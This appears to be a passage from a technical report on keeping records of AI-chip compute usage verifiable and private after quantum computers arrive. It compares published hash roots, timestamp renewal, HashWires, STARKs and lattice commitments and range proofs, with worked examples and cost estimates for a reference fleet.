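An operator can also prove a date without a signature by publishing the root of the day's hash tree where many people will see and keep it. Bayer and colleagues suggested newspaper advertisements, since libraries in many places preserve newspapers on microfilm. The company Surety has run a timestamp service this way since 1995, and its hashes were still appearing in the New York Times in 2018, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020).

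In the example with the secret 2028 machine, a root printed in 2027 would have exposed the fraud. The altered files have different hashes, and the operator can't change newspapers that are already in libraries. An auditor who knew about the 2028 machine could still trust an honest operator's 2027 record, because the printed root shows that the record existed a year before the machine.

Published roots have several limits:

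- **The hash function has to last.** Haber and Stornetta point out that if somebody breaks a payment system's authentication, the payments already made remain valid, but if somebody breaks the hash function behind a set of timestamps, all of them become doubtful. The archive has to rehash the documents and publish a new root before that happens.
- **Somebody has to be able to find the root.** Haber and Stornetta, in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, list the reliable availability of certain hash values as one of the two things their scheme depends on. A website that the operator controls wouldn't be enough.
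- **A root doesn't show that a record is the only version.** An operator could publish roots for a true file and a false one, then reveal whichever was more convenient. The regulator should therefore accept only one root per fleet per day, in a place agreed beforehand.
- **A root doesn't show that the record was honest.** If the operator could already forge signatures in 2027, the newspaper gives a reliable date for a forgery.

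Despite these limits, publishing is worthwhile because it costs little and fails for different reasons than a signature does. An operator could publish a root every day and also get an SLH-DSA timestamp for each one.

### Who has to act

Most renewals don't need the operator's help, because they involve only public data.

| Task | What it requires | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Renew the timestamps | The old timestamps | Anyone with a copy |
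| Rehash the record | The full public record, 28 gigabytes | Anyone with a copy |
| Replace the added hashes if their hash function weakens | The secret openings, 16 gigabytes | Normally only the operator |

The regulator should do the first two tasks itself, because an operator that broke the rules would benefit from letting its evidence lapse. The regulator therefore needs its own copy of the full record from the day the operator files it, which would also make it harder to swap in altered files before a renewal. Somebody at the regulator also has to follow research on the algorithms in use, since the standard leaves it to archives and owners to notice when one is weakening.

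In LINCOS, too, a separate evidence service renews the timestamps, but only the document's owner can renew the commitments. Braun and colleagues hoped to remove the owner from this step, and in 2018 Geihs wrote that doing so still needed research.

If the operator goes bankrupt in 2035, the regulator can keep renewing timestamps, and the old range proofs will still show that the totals were within the limit. But nobody can find out the exact totals unless the openings survive. The operator could split the openings between the regulator, a court, an auditor and a foreign partner, so that any three could recover them. However, three holders could also work together to read the counts while the operator was still in business. Sharing only the openings of the 24 quarterly totals would reduce this risk, because quarterly totals reveal much less than daily counts. These openings would take up less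 than 2 kilobytes.

The regulator might disappear instead, for example if a treaty collapsed in 2028. Nobody would then be responsible for the 2029 renewal. An operator could request it from any timestamp service, but a dishonest operator wouldn't. A treaty should therefore have authorities in at least two countries hold the record and renew it independently, since one renewal is enough. If they all missed it, a new timestamp after 2032 couldn't repair the gap, and the auditor would have to rely on roots that somebody had published in time.

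## Range proofs built from hash functions

Renewed timestamps can preserve a range proof made before quantum computers break elliptic-curve cryptography, but they don't help an operator who has to prove something new afterwards. New range proofs can be built from hash functions alone, which should remain secure. The simplest kind covers only one chip's count. A more general kind, the STARK, can cover a whole fleet's hidden total, but it is about a thousand times as long as a Bulletproof.

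### A chain of hashes

Suppose a chip can count up to 10 and has counted 3. It picks a random seed, hashes it 10 − 3 = 7 times, signs the result and gives the operator the seed. To prove that the count is at most 5, the operator hashes the seed twice and reveals the result. The verifier hashes that value 10 − 5 = 5 more times and gets the value the chip signed.

If the count had been 6, the chip would have signed the seed hashed only four times. The operator would then need an input that produces the signed value after five hashes, such as one that hashes to the seed. Nobody knows how to run a good hash function backwards to find such an input.

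The verifier doesn't learn the count, because the revealed value looks random whether it is the seed itself or the result of hashing the seed twice. Anyone can hash the revealed value once more to prove that the count is at most 6, but that weaker claim is also true.

The chip has to build the chain itself, because an operator who built it could hash the seed ten times and "prove" that any count was 0. A compute record already relies on the chip to report its count correctly, so this requires no extra trust, but the chip's signature must also resist quantum computers.

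Rivest and Shamir proposed such chains for small payments in 1996. They are too slow for large numbers. At ten million hashes a second, computing a chain for one chip-day of up to 86.4 million units would take about nine seconds, but a chain for up to 10¹⁴ units would take about 116 days.

*HashWires* (Chalkias, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) solves this by using a separate hash chain for each digit. Suppose the maximum is 9,999 and the count is 6,002. The chip commits to the difference, 3,997, with chains of 3, 9, 9 and 7 hashes. To prove that the count is at most 8,400, the operator must show that the difference is at least 1,599. But the chain for the last digit has only 7 hashes, so it can't prove the final 9 in 1,599.

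The chip therefore also commits to 3,989, 3,899 and 2,999, an example from the companion article *HashWires range proofs from hash functions* (2021). For any number up to 3,997, at least one of the four commitments has digits that are all large enough. The commitment to 2,999 works for 1,599, for example. None of them can prove a number above 3,997. Some counts need fewer commitments than others, so the chip adds random dummies and shuffles the list to avoid revealing the count.

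| 64-bit range proof | Size | Time to make | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproof | 672 bytes | 6.5 ms | 0.94 ms |
| HashWires, digits from 0 to 15 | 657 bytes | 0.10 ms | 0.03 ms |
| HashWires, digits from 0 to 255 | 369 bytes | 0.26 ms | 0.23 ms |

The times are from a laptop. Chalkias and colleagues list 692 bytes for the Bulletproof, but their formula gives 672. They warn that the comparison is unfair to Bulletproofs, which don't need a trusted party to make the commitment. A second HashWires proof from the same commitment might leak information, so a chip that is likely to be asked several questions has to prepare several copies. Preparing 60 copies would still take less time than making one Bulletproof.

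HashWires works well for a limit on each chip. For a limit on the whole fleet, the operator could choose a threshold for each chip, as long as the thresholds added up to no more than the limit. But if the fleet's total was close to the limit, the thresholds would have to be close to the chips' actual counts, which would reveal roughly how much each chip had been used. A trusted processor could instead collect all the counts and sign one chain for the total. This would be simple and require little computation, but anyone who compromised the processor could falsify the fleet's total.

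### Commitments that don't add

A hash commitment to a count *m* is

C = hash(*m*, *r*)

where *r* is a fresh random value. It is binding because nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Its hiding depends on a different property, that the outputs look random, and Chalkias and colleagues point out that neither property implies the other. A function that copied the count into its output could still be binding, for example. Nobody has found a weakness like that in SHA-256.

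A 32-byte *r* would let an attacker with unlimited computing power rule out about 37% of the possible counts, because no value of *r* would produce the hash with those counts. With a 47-byte *r*, about 2¹²⁰ values would produce the hash for each count, so the attacker would learn almost nothing. An 8-byte count and a 47-byte *r* still fit in one SHA-256 block, so the longer value requires no extra hashing.

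Communitycoins wanted three things from a replacement for Pedersen commitments: security against quantum computers, addition and a short range proof. Hash commitments provide the first but not the second, so the operator has to prove in zero knowledge that:

- it knows a count and a random value behind every commitment that the chips signed;
- the counts add up to some total M;
- M is at most the limit.

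With Pedersen commitments, an inspector could choose any group of chips or days and calculate a commitment to its total. With hash commitments, each new total needs a proof from someone who holds the openings. Two companies under a joint limit would have a harder problem, because neither could see the other's counts. They would have to agree on separate limits or use a much more complicated method to make one proof together.

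### How a STARK works

STARK stands for "scalable transparent argument of knowledge". "Transparent" means that nobody has to create secret parameters in advance. The prover starts by writing the computation as a table. For three readings of 3, 1 and 2, the part that adds them up is:

| Row | Count | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |

A real table has many more entries, covering every step of each hash calculation and the comparison with the limit. With ordinary fractions instead of the wrap-around arithmetic of a real proof, the method is:

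1. The prover finds a polynomial that passes through each column. The counts give *c*(*x*) = 1.5*x*² − 6.5*x* + 8 and the totals give *s*(*x*) = 0.5*x*² − 0.5*x* + 3.
2. Each total should equal the previous total plus the new count, so *s*(*x* + 1) − *s*(*x*) − *c*(*x* + 1) has to be 0 at *x* = 1 and *x* = 2. A polynomial that is 0 at both points is a multiple of (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2). This one is −1.5(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2).
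3. The prover evaluates *c*, *s* and the quotient, −1.5, at many more points than the table has rows. It puts all these values in a Merkle tree and publishes the root.
4. The verifier picks a random point, say 10, and the prover opens *s*(10) = 48, *s*(11) = 58 and *c*(11) = 118. Then 58 − 48 − 118 = −108, which matches −1.5 × 9 × 8.

Suppose the prover changes the last total from 6 to 5. The rule now fails at *x* = 2, so no polynomial can be the quotient. Whatever constant the prover commits to instead, the two sides are different quadratics and agree at most at two points. Real polynomials can have tens of millions of coefficients, but there are 2¹²⁸ or more numbers to pick from, so checking a random point almost always exposes the cheating.

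A cheater could also fill the Merkle tree with values that don't lie on any suitable polynomial. A test called FRI guards against this. *FASTAR* (2026), which presents a hardware design for speeding up FRI, describes the test as the main bottleneck in STARKs and divides it into a commit phase and a query phase.

In the commit phase, the prover repeatedly halves the degree of the polynomial. It splits *c*(*x*) into its even part, 1.5*x*² + 8, and its odd part, −6.5*x*. It then divides the odd part by *x*, multiplies the result by a random number, say 2, and adds it to the even part. With *y* written for *x*², this gives 1.5*y* + 8 + 2 × (−6.5) = 1.5*y* − 5. The prover commits to this shorter polynomial with a new Merkle tree and folds again until only a constant is left.

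In the query phase, the verifier checks the folding at random positions. At *x* = 2 and *x* = −2 the original values are 1 and 27. The even part is their average, 14, and the coefficient of the odd part is (1 − 27)/4 = −6.5. The folded value should be 14 + 2 × (−6.5) = 1, which matches 1.5 × 4 − 5 = 1.

For an archived proof, the prover gets the random choices by hashing everything sent so far, as with a Bulletproof. A basic STARK doesn't hide the table, because every opened value reveals some information about it. A zero-knowledge version adds random rows and never opens the original ones.

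### How many positions to open

A STARK's length depends mostly on how many positions the verifier opens. If a cheater's values agree with a suitable polynomial at half the points, each random opening has a 1/2 chance of missing the cheating, and 128 openings all miss it with probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

Folding complicates this calculation. It mixes two lists of values at random, and two lists that are each far from every suitable polynomial might combine into one that is close. A *proximity gap* is a theorem that this happens for only a few unlucky random numbers. The more agreement such a theorem rules out, the fewer openings a proof needs. When the prover evaluates each polynomial at four times as many points as it has coefficients, the figures are:

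| What the designer relies on | Chance that one opening misses the cheating | Openings for an error of 2⁻¹²⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| The range where at most one polynomial can fit (proved) | 62.5% | 189 |
| The Johnson bound, with a small margin (proved) | 55% | 149 |
| "Capacity", the theoretical optimum (conjectured) | 25% | 64 |

Many proof systems set their parameters by assuming the conjecture, because it more than halved the number of openings needed. In November 2025, Crites and Stewart proved in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* that several versions are false, including ones used for FRI and its newer relatives STIR and WHIR. According to zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*, six papers on the subject appeared within a week. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) later gave a simple counterexample.

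These results didn't break deployed systems, and an episode of the podcast Zero Knowledge describes their effect on conjectured security as slight. But 64 openings would be a poor choice for a record that has to last 20 years. The Ethereum Foundation offered a $1 million Proximity Prize for settling what remained of the conjectures, which *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out in detail.

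Much of the answer came in September 2026. In *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity*, Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed how to find every polynomial that fits a list of values, even when the agreement is only slightly above the theoretical minimum. Jeronimo extended the technique to proximity gaps almost immediately. In *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity*, Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026) explain both proofs and report that AI helped find them.

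The new theorems are compatible with the counterexamples because the theorems hold at any *fixed* distance from capacity, while the gap in Krachun and colleagues' counterexample shrinks as the list of values gets longer.

They don't yet justify shorter proofs for compute records, for two reasons. First, as many as *n*ᶜ random numbers may be unlucky, where *n* is the number of points and *c* grows as the distance from capacity shrinks. *On Proximity Gaps for One-Point Algebraic Geometric Codes* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2026) shows how fast such exponents can grow in the original decoding result. With 2²⁸ points and an exponent of 10, the limit would be 2²⁸⁰, which is more than the 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit numbers.

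Second, the theorems need arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime. The fastest systems for proving hashes use binary fields, where 1 + 1 = 0. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers showed in October that no comparable general guarantee holds beyond the Johnson bound in binary fields. The Johnson bound is therefore the right basis for a long-lived record.

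Even there, the standard theorems lose some security. The chance of an unlucky mix is about *n*/*q*, where *q* is how many numbers the verifier can choose from. Chiesa and colleagues put the usual loss at 20 to 30 bits. They reduce this loss by mixing the lists *f* and *g* as *f*(*x*) + (*α* + *βx*)*g*(*x*), with two random numbers instead of one. In an example with 2²⁰ points and 128-bit numbers, this lowers the error from 2⁻¹⁰⁸ to about 2⁻¹²². Using bigger numbers is simpler, and leanVM, a proof system for Ethereum, uses 192 bits.

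### Provers with quantum computers

A prover can't use Shor's algorithm on a STARK, because the proof contains no discrete logarithm to find. Setty (2026), who built the fast hash-based proof system BinarySpartan, still calls it only "plausibly post-quantum secure". Chiesa, Manohar and Spooner gave grounds for that expectation in 2019, when they proved that proofs of this general type stay sound against a quantum prover under two conditions. The hash function must behave like a random function that the prover can query in superposition, and the interactive version of the proof must be sound in every round separately, so that a cheater can't build up an advantage gradually. Researchers have proved that FRI meets the second condition.

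Ignoring constant factors, a prover who evaluates the hash function *t* times can forge a proof with a probability of at most

*t*²*ε* + *t*³/2^λ

where *ε* is the chance of success in one ordinary attempt and λ is the length of the hash in bits. The first term covers a search for lucky random choices, which Grover's algorithm speeds up. The second covers finding two inputs with the same hash, which would let the prover change a value in the Merkle tree.

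The square makes the loss of 20 to 30 bits more serious. With 128-bit numbers and 2²⁸ points, the mixing error is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the theorem guarantees security only up to about 2⁵⁰ evaluations. At one microsecond per evaluation, a speed Google's researchers called fantastical, one quantum computer would need 36 years and a thousand would need a little over one year. With 192-bit numbers, the 150 or so openings become the weakest part, at about 2⁶⁵ evaluations, which would take one machine nearly a million years. Two hundred openings would raise the figure to 2⁸⁶, about the level at which the 256-bit hash becomes the limit.

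An inspector can therefore accept a well-designed STARK without knowing when the operator made it, which is impossible with a Bulletproof. The date still matters for the chips' signatures if they use elliptic curves.

Software errors may be a bigger risk than quantum provers. *Isabelle/STARK* (2026) connects a machine-checked soundness proof to an executable verifier, so the proof applies to the program as well as the design. It also cites a separate project that proves FRI's soundness in Lean, with one supporting lemma still unproved. An archive should prefer a verifier with a machine-checked soundness proof and store the verifier's source code with the record.

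### Google's compressed proof

Google's zero-knowledge proof that it has circuits for breaking elliptic curves began as a set of STARKs. Babbush and colleagues used SP1, a system for proving that an ordinary program ran correctly. Their program simulated each secret circuit on 9,024 test inputs, chosen by hashing the circuit, and checked the results and the numbers of qubits and gates. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass all the tests with a probability of about 2⁻¹³⁰.

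SP1 split billions of processor steps into pieces of about 4 million, made a STARK for each piece and combined these into one. Up to that point, the proof relied only on hash functions. But SP1's STARKs aren't zero-knowledge, so publishing the result might have revealed something about the circuits. Google therefore used a final proof in another system, Groth16, to show that the STARK was valid.

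Groth16 proofs are tiny (192 bytes in Chalkias and colleagues' comparison) and hide their contents perfectly. But they rely on elliptic curves, so anyone who could compute discrete logarithms could recover the secret numbers behind Groth16's public parameters and forge a proof of any claim. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough quantum computer could forge their own proof, but consider it sound for now because no such machine exists. The security company Trail of Bits forged one without a quantum computer, by exploiting software flaws that Google has since fixed.

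This hardly matters for Google, because the proof had to convince people in 2026 and Schrottenloher has since published open circuits with similar resource requirements. A compute record made with the same method would have the same weakness as one that used Bulletproofs, even though the operator started with quantum-resistant proofs.

Keeping the original STARK as well might not help, because publishing it could expose the counts if it isn't zero-knowledge. The operator could instead give it to a trusted auditor in confidence. It would be better to use a zero-knowledge STARK and leave out the compression, which saves less than a megabyte per proof. When a company describes a proof as hash-based, regulators should ask about the last step, because that step produces the proof they will check.

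### What STARKs would cost the reference fleet

A single STARK for a whole quarter would need a table of about 100 gigabytes, so it is easier to make one each day. The daily proof shows that the operator can open all 100,000 commitments and that the counts add up to the daily total in a new hash commitment. At the end of the quarter, a much smaller proof adds up about 91 daily totals and compares the result with the limit. Later proofs about any group of days also take less computation because they can start from the daily totals.

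The public part of the daily proof can be short if it refers to the root of that day's Merkle tree. The prover then has to recompute the tree as well as the commitments. That takes about 300,000 runs of SHA-256's compression function, one for each commitment and two for each pair of hashes in the tree. Adding up the counts takes little extra work.

BinarySpartan proves 401,000 SHA-256 hashes a second on a laptop, according to Setty. At that speed, a day's proof would take about 0.75 seconds and all six years about 27 minutes. Zero-knowledge masking and 192-bit numbers could make this slower, but even if it were ten times slower, all six years would take less than five hours.

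General-purpose systems such as SP1 are far less efficient. Rothblum, who helped design a rival system called Flock, writes that they take 10,000 to a million times as long as running the program itself. At that rate, six years of proofs would take between a week and two years on one processor core that can do ten million hashes a second. Flock is much faster because it only proves many copies of one fixed circuit. The hash commitments fit that pattern well, but the sum links the copies together, so proving the sum would take some extra work.

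The proof sizes can be estimated from the openings. One day's extended table would fill a Merkle tree with about 2²⁴ leaves of 16 numbers each. If every folding step makes the table 16 times smaller, there are four more trees. One opening across all five trees needs 80 hashes of 32 bytes and 80 numbers of 24 bytes, or 4,480 bytes, so 150 openings take up about 670 kilobytes. Newer tests such as STIR and WHIR would produce smaller proofs because they open fewer positions.

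| Range proofs for six years | Total size | What they prove |
|---|---|---|
| 24 Bulletproofs | 16 KB | The fleet's total is within the limit, if the proofs date from before the break |
| HashWires, one per chip per quarter | 0.9 GB | Each chip is within its own limit |
| A STARK for each day | 1.5 GB | The commitments add up to the daily totals |

The 24 quarterly STARKs would add only a few megabytes. The proofs take up a small share of a quantum-resistant record, whose ML-DSA-87 signatures alone take up a terabyte. Checking a daily proof would take about 3 milliseconds of hashing, plus 20 milliseconds to rebuild that day's tree from the public commitments, so an inspector could check all six years in under a minute.

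STARKs can also prove new claims about an old Pedersen commitment, such as that its total was below a stricter limit, if the operator also published a hash of the committed values before elliptic-curve cryptography was broken. The operator proves that the same total and random value open both the commitment and the hash, and that the total is below the new limit. The proof has to reproduce the commitment's elliptic-curve arithmetic, which might take as much work as tens of thousands of hashes, but this is still less work than the fleet's proof for one day.

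## Commitments and range proofs built from lattices

Cryptographers designed lattice commitments to resist quantum computers. Like Pedersen commitments, they can be added together, so an inspector could choose any group of chips or days and calculate a commitment to its total. With hash commitments, which can't be added this way, every new total needs a proof from somebody who holds all the openings. However, each lattice commitment takes up nearly 200 times as much space as a Pedersen commitment, and its security depends on the difficulty of problems for which Anthropic found a new quantum algorithm in November 2026.

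### A commitment made from small numbers

A lattice commitment to a message *m* is

*t* = A*r* + B*m* (mod *q*)

A and B are public tables of random numbers, *r* is a random list, and *m* is the count written as a list of bits. Both lists must be short, meaning their entries are small numbers such as −1, 0 and 1. Without this rule, anybody could cheat with ordinary algebra.

In a toy version with single numbers, let *q* = 101 and *t* = 23*r* + 45*m* mod *q*, where *r* must lie between −5 and 5 and *m* between 0 and 4. A commitment to 1 with *r* = 2 is 91. To open it as 0, a cheater has to solve 23*r* = 91 mod *q*. The only solution is 83, which is equivalent to −18 and outside the permitted range, so the opening fails. No other permitted pair gives 91 either.

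If the rule allowed *m* up to 6, the cheater could also open 91 as 6 with *r* = 1. The difference between the two openings is (−1, 5), and 23 × (−1) + 45 × 5 = 202, which is 0 mod 101. The same happens at full size. Two openings of one commitment always satisfy

A(*r* − *r*′) + B(*m* − *m*′) = 0 (mod *q*)

so anyone who has both has found a short list that solves this equation. All the solutions together form a regular grid, or lattice, and finding a short one is called the short integer solution problem (SIS). With two numbers it takes a minute by hand. With about 3,000, nobody knows a feasible method, even on a quantum computer.

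Hiding usually depends on a related problem, learning with errors (LWE), which also protects ML-DSA's private keys. As long as LWE is hard, A*r* looks random and masks B*m*.

### How many readings fit in one total

Adding two lattice commitments gives a commitment to the sum, but the random lists are added too, so their entries can get larger. In the toy version, a commitment to 1 with *r* = 5 is 59, and a commitment to 0 with *r* = 5 is 14. Their sum is 73. An inspector has to accept *r* from −10 to 10 for a sum of two commitments. The sum is then no longer binding, because 73 opens both as 1 with *r* = 10 and as 0 with *r* = −10.

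Adding two readings bit by bit, without carrying, still gives the correct total. For example, 3 and 1, written lowest bit first as (1, 1) and (1, 0), add up to (2, 1), which represents 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4.

Real parameters leave room for many more additions. A common rule of thumb for about 128-bit security is that finding a solution is infeasible if its length is below

2^(2√(0.00633 × *S*))

where *S* is the size of the commitment in bits. Suppose that *t* consists of 1,024 numbers of 48 bits each, or 6,144 bytes. The limit is then about 2³⁵. Keeping the message hidden takes an *r* of about 3,072 entries, and the message takes up another 256 places, mostly zeros. After N additions, no entry exceeds N, so two openings of the sum can differ by a list of length at most 115N. This stays below the limit for up to about 360 million readings, and the reference fleet makes 219 million.

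This calculation assumes the worst case, in which an operator chooses every *r* so that the entries never cancel when the lists are added. Each chip has to check that every entry of *r* is −1, 0 or 1 before it signs, because a single reading with large entries could use up the whole allowance. If the chips chose *r* themselves, positive and negative entries would mostly cancel, and a typical entry in the six-year sum would be about 12,000 instead of up to 219 million.

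An operator that needs only smaller totals can use shorter commitments:

| Largest group an inspector can add up | Commitment | All 219 million readings |
|---|---|---|
| One day, 100,000 readings | 3,072 bytes | 0.7 TB |
| One quarter, 9.1 million readings | 4,608 bytes | 1.0 TB |
| All six years | 6,144 bytes | 1.3 TB |

These are estimates for a 48-bit *q*, not the parameters of a published scheme.

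### Making one property unconditional

A designer of lattice commitments can make either hiding or binding unconditional, though not both, by changing the lengths of the lists. *Post-Quantum Commitment Schemes* (Alkeilani Alkadri, 2015) surveys both kinds, including hiding schemes based on SIS and binding ones based on LWE.

Hiding becomes unconditional, up to a negligible error, when *r* has far more possible values than *t*. Every message then fits *t* about equally well, so unlimited computing power doesn't help an attacker. Binding becomes unconditional when *t* is so long that short openings can reach only a tiny fraction of its possible values, so almost certainly no commitment has two short openings. Between these extremes, commitments are shortest, but both properties hold only against attackers with limited computing power.

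For commitments that an inspector can add over all six years, the sizes are roughly:

| Unconditional property | Commitment | All readings | What a future lattice attack could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6,144 bytes | 1.3 TB | Reveal old counts and change openings |
| Hiding | 7,680 bytes | 1.7 TB | Change openings |
| Binding | 23,040 bytes | 5.0 TB | Reveal old counts |

Unconditional hiding needs an *r* of about 39,000 entries, but this affects the chip's work more than the record's size. Unconditional hiding is the better choice for a record that has to stay secret for decades, because timestamps can preserve binding but not secrecy.

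### How a lattice range proof works

To prove that a total is within a limit, the operator commits to the bits of the difference between them. The proof must show that each committed value is 0 or 1, that the bits match the sum of the chips' commitments, and that the opening of that sum is short.

The first step, checking that every entry in a list is a bit, is easy with whole numbers. For any whole number *b*, the product *b*(*b* − 1) is 0 if *b* is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise, so if these products add up to 0 across the list, every entry is a bit. A Bulletproof has to check each bit with its own random weight, because its arithmetic wraps around and has no positive or negative numbers.

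Lattice arithmetic also wraps around, so a cheater might make the products add up to a multiple of *q*. With *q* = 101, the list (11, 10, 2, 0) gives 110 + 90 + 2 + 0 = 202, which counts as 0. Read as four "bits", the list stands for 11 + 20 + 8 = 39, although four bits can't exceed 15. The operator prevents this by first proving that the entries are fairly small. If they all lie between −4 and 4, the four products can't add up to more than 80, so the sum can't wrap around.

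The check for smallness can be approximate. The verifier adds and subtracts the entries at random, and a list with big entries usually gives a big result. The list above might give 11 + 10 − 2 = 19, whereas four real bits can't give more than 4. A cheater's big entries could cancel, as in 11 − 10 = 1, so the verifier asks for many combinations, typically 256. The prover masks the results so that they reveal nothing useful about the bits.

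The prover shows that it knows a short *r* by sending *z* = *y* + *cr*, where *y* is a random mask and *c* is the verifier's challenge. ML-DSA signing works in much the same way. The challenge has to be small so that *z* stays short, and there have to be too many possible challenges to guess. Polynomials with small coefficients meet both requirements. For example, there are 3²⁵⁶ polynomials with 256 coefficients that are each −1, 0 or 1.

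The quarterly limit is also difficult to handle because a fleet running at full speed for a quarter would do about 2⁴⁹·⁵ units of computing, more than a 48-bit *q* can represent. If the proof compared only the totals, a fleet that did *q* units more than it reported would appear compliant. The proof therefore has to check the sum one binary digit at a time and account for carries, as in addition on paper.

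### Proof systems since 2022

Lyubashevsky, Nguyen and Plançon introduced the single check for a whole list of bits in *Lattice-Based Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Applications* (2022). Their proof that somebody knows a short secret list takes about 14 kilobytes for a list of ordinary size, less than half as much as earlier lattice proofs. It also shows the exact length of the list, whereas many older proofs showed only that the list was not much longer than allowed.

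Later systems are better suited to larger statements. LaBRADOR (Beullens and Seiler, 2023) splits a list into pieces, combines them at random and proves the smaller result in the same way. Its proof for about a million multiplication constraints is 58 kilobytes. Greyhound (Nguyen and Seiler, 2024) uses LaBRADOR to prove the value of a committed polynomial. For a polynomial with about a billion coefficients, the proof is 53 kilobytes. LatticeFold+ (Boneh and Chen, 2025) merges many statements into one that the prover can prove later. Its new range proof helps make its prover five to ten times faster than its predecessor's.

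| Proof | Size | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Bulletproof | 672 bytes | One number has at most 64 bits |
| Lyubashevsky, Nguyen and Plançon | about 14 KB | One committed list is short |
| Greyhound | 53 KB | One value of a polynomial with a billion coefficients |
| LaBRADOR | 58 KB | A million multiplication constraints |
| STARK for the reference fleet | about 670 KB | 100,000 hash commitments add up to a daily total |

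The 2022 method suits a compute record best, because addition reduces a quarter's data to one commitment and about 50 bits. LaBRADOR has an advantage only with far more data, and its basic version isn't zero-knowledge, so the operator would have to mask the counts before using it.

None of these systems has the track record of Bulletproofs. In June 2026 Communitycoins reported that lattice commitments could resist quantum attacks and support addition, but that every range proof for them seemed recent, large or unproven in practice. That description is still fair for an archive, which can't easily replace a flawed proof 20 years later.

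### Folding against a quantum prover

Some lattice proofs use folding to reduce their length, as Bulletproofs do. For example, if the public numbers are (3, 5) and the secret list is (1, 2), the public result is 3 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 13. The prover sends the cross products 5 × 1 = 5 and 3 × 2 = 6. If the verifier's challenge is 2, the public numbers fold into 2 × 3 + 5 = 11 and the secret list into 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The new result is 11 × 5 = 55, which matches 5 + 2 × 13 + 4 × 6.

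The secret's largest entry has grown from 2 to 5. This wouldn't matter in a Bulletproof, but a lattice proof relies on short lists, so the growth weakens its conclusion. An early lattice version by Bootle and colleagues shows only that the prover knows a short opening of 8ᵗ times the commitment, where *t* is the number of folds. Albrecht and Lai reduced this factor, called slack, to 2ᵗ and eliminated it for certain rings, though not the ones used in the NIST standards.

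A 6,144-byte commitment from the reference fleet would take four folds, which gives a slack factor of 4,096 in the early version and 16 in the later one. A commitment to a quarter's total allows a slack of only about 40, so the early version would need longer commitments.

Soundness is also harder to prove against quantum provers. To show that a convincing prover must know an opening, cryptographers imagine recording the prover's answer, rewinding the prover and asking it a different question. Three answers per fold are enough to work out the secret. But measuring a quantum prover's answer changes its state irreversibly, so it may not be able to answer again. For several years, the soundness proofs for lattice versions therefore covered only non-quantum provers, even though designers described these versions as post-quantum.

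*Quantum Rewinding for Many-Round Protocols* (Lai, Malavolta and Spooner, 2022) closed this gap by proving that lattice proofs of the Bulletproofs kind are sound against quantum provers if LWE is hard for quantum computers. The commitment has to be *collapsing*, meaning that a prover can't tell whether someone has measured its whole answer or only checked that it is valid. The paper shows that lattice commitments have this property and keep it after folding. Its rewinding method estimates the prover's chance of success before each further question and repairs the prover's state afterwards.

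Ordinary binding doesn't guarantee the collapsing property. Yan (2023), in *General Non-interactive Quantum Commitments Are Compatible with Quantum Rewinding*, proved that a version of this property is equivalent to the simpler condition that nobody can open a commitment to one message and then to a different one. But the theorem doesn't cover commitments much shorter than their messages, the kind folding needs.

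The 2022 theorem covers proofs in which a live verifier chooses the challenges. In an archived proof, a hash replaces the verifier, and that replacement needs a separate argument that it is secure against quantum provers. Security also depends on the number of available challenges. Attema, Cramer and Kohl showed that a cheating prover's chance of success is at most twice the number of folds divided by the number of challenges. With four folds and 512 challenges, that bound is 1 in 64, so the prover would have to repeat the proof about 22 times.

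### What lattices would cost the reference fleet

The commitments account for nearly all the extra storage. At 6,144 bytes each, they take up 1.3 terabytes, compared with 7 gigabytes for Pedersen or hash commitments. Allowing 60 kilobytes for each of the 24 range proofs adds less than 1.5 megabytes. ML-DSA-87 signatures already take up a terabyte, so lattice commitments would make a quantum-resistant record a little more than twice as big.

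The commitments would require little computation. Checking one takes roughly 20,000 multiplications per chip per day. An inspector would need about 224 billion additions to compute the six-year total, which would take about four minutes on a processor core that does a billion a second. The openings don't have to grow much, because the operator can regenerate each *r* from a 32-byte seed, but the hiding is then no longer unconditional.

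Hash commitments with STARKs would need less than 9 gigabytes for the same six years and depend on better-understood assumptions. Lattice commitments are worth the extra terabyte only if inspectors want to choose their own groups of chips or days and get a short proof for each. An operator that reports only 24 quarterly totals has little reason to use lattice commitments.

### Anthropic's quantum algorithm

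The 48-bit numbers in these commitments come from polynomials, which make the scheme faster. In the rings that NIST's standards use, each polynomial has *n* coefficients and X*ⁿ* counts as −1. Multiplying by X then shifts every coefficient one place and flips the sign of the one that wraps around. With *n* = 4, for example, (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (−4, 1, 2, 3). One polynomial can therefore represent an *n* × *n* block of the table A. The ring's degree is *n*, and the rank, *k*, is roughly the number of polynomials in the secret. Lattices with this pattern are called module lattices, and the rest are called unstructured.

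On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices. 每日天使 (2026), in *人类最强加密防线被破解？*, reports that an internal version of Claude found the results and wrote proofs of 132 main theorems in the proof-checking language Lean. One paper contains a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure of some module lattices. Other findings in the papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices.

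The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, had received the results two weeks earlier. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the running time is roughly

*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*)

where poly(*k*) is some fixed power of the rank, or a sum of such powers. For a fixed rank this is *quasi-polynomial*. It grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but far more slowly than the exponential time that earlier attacks need.

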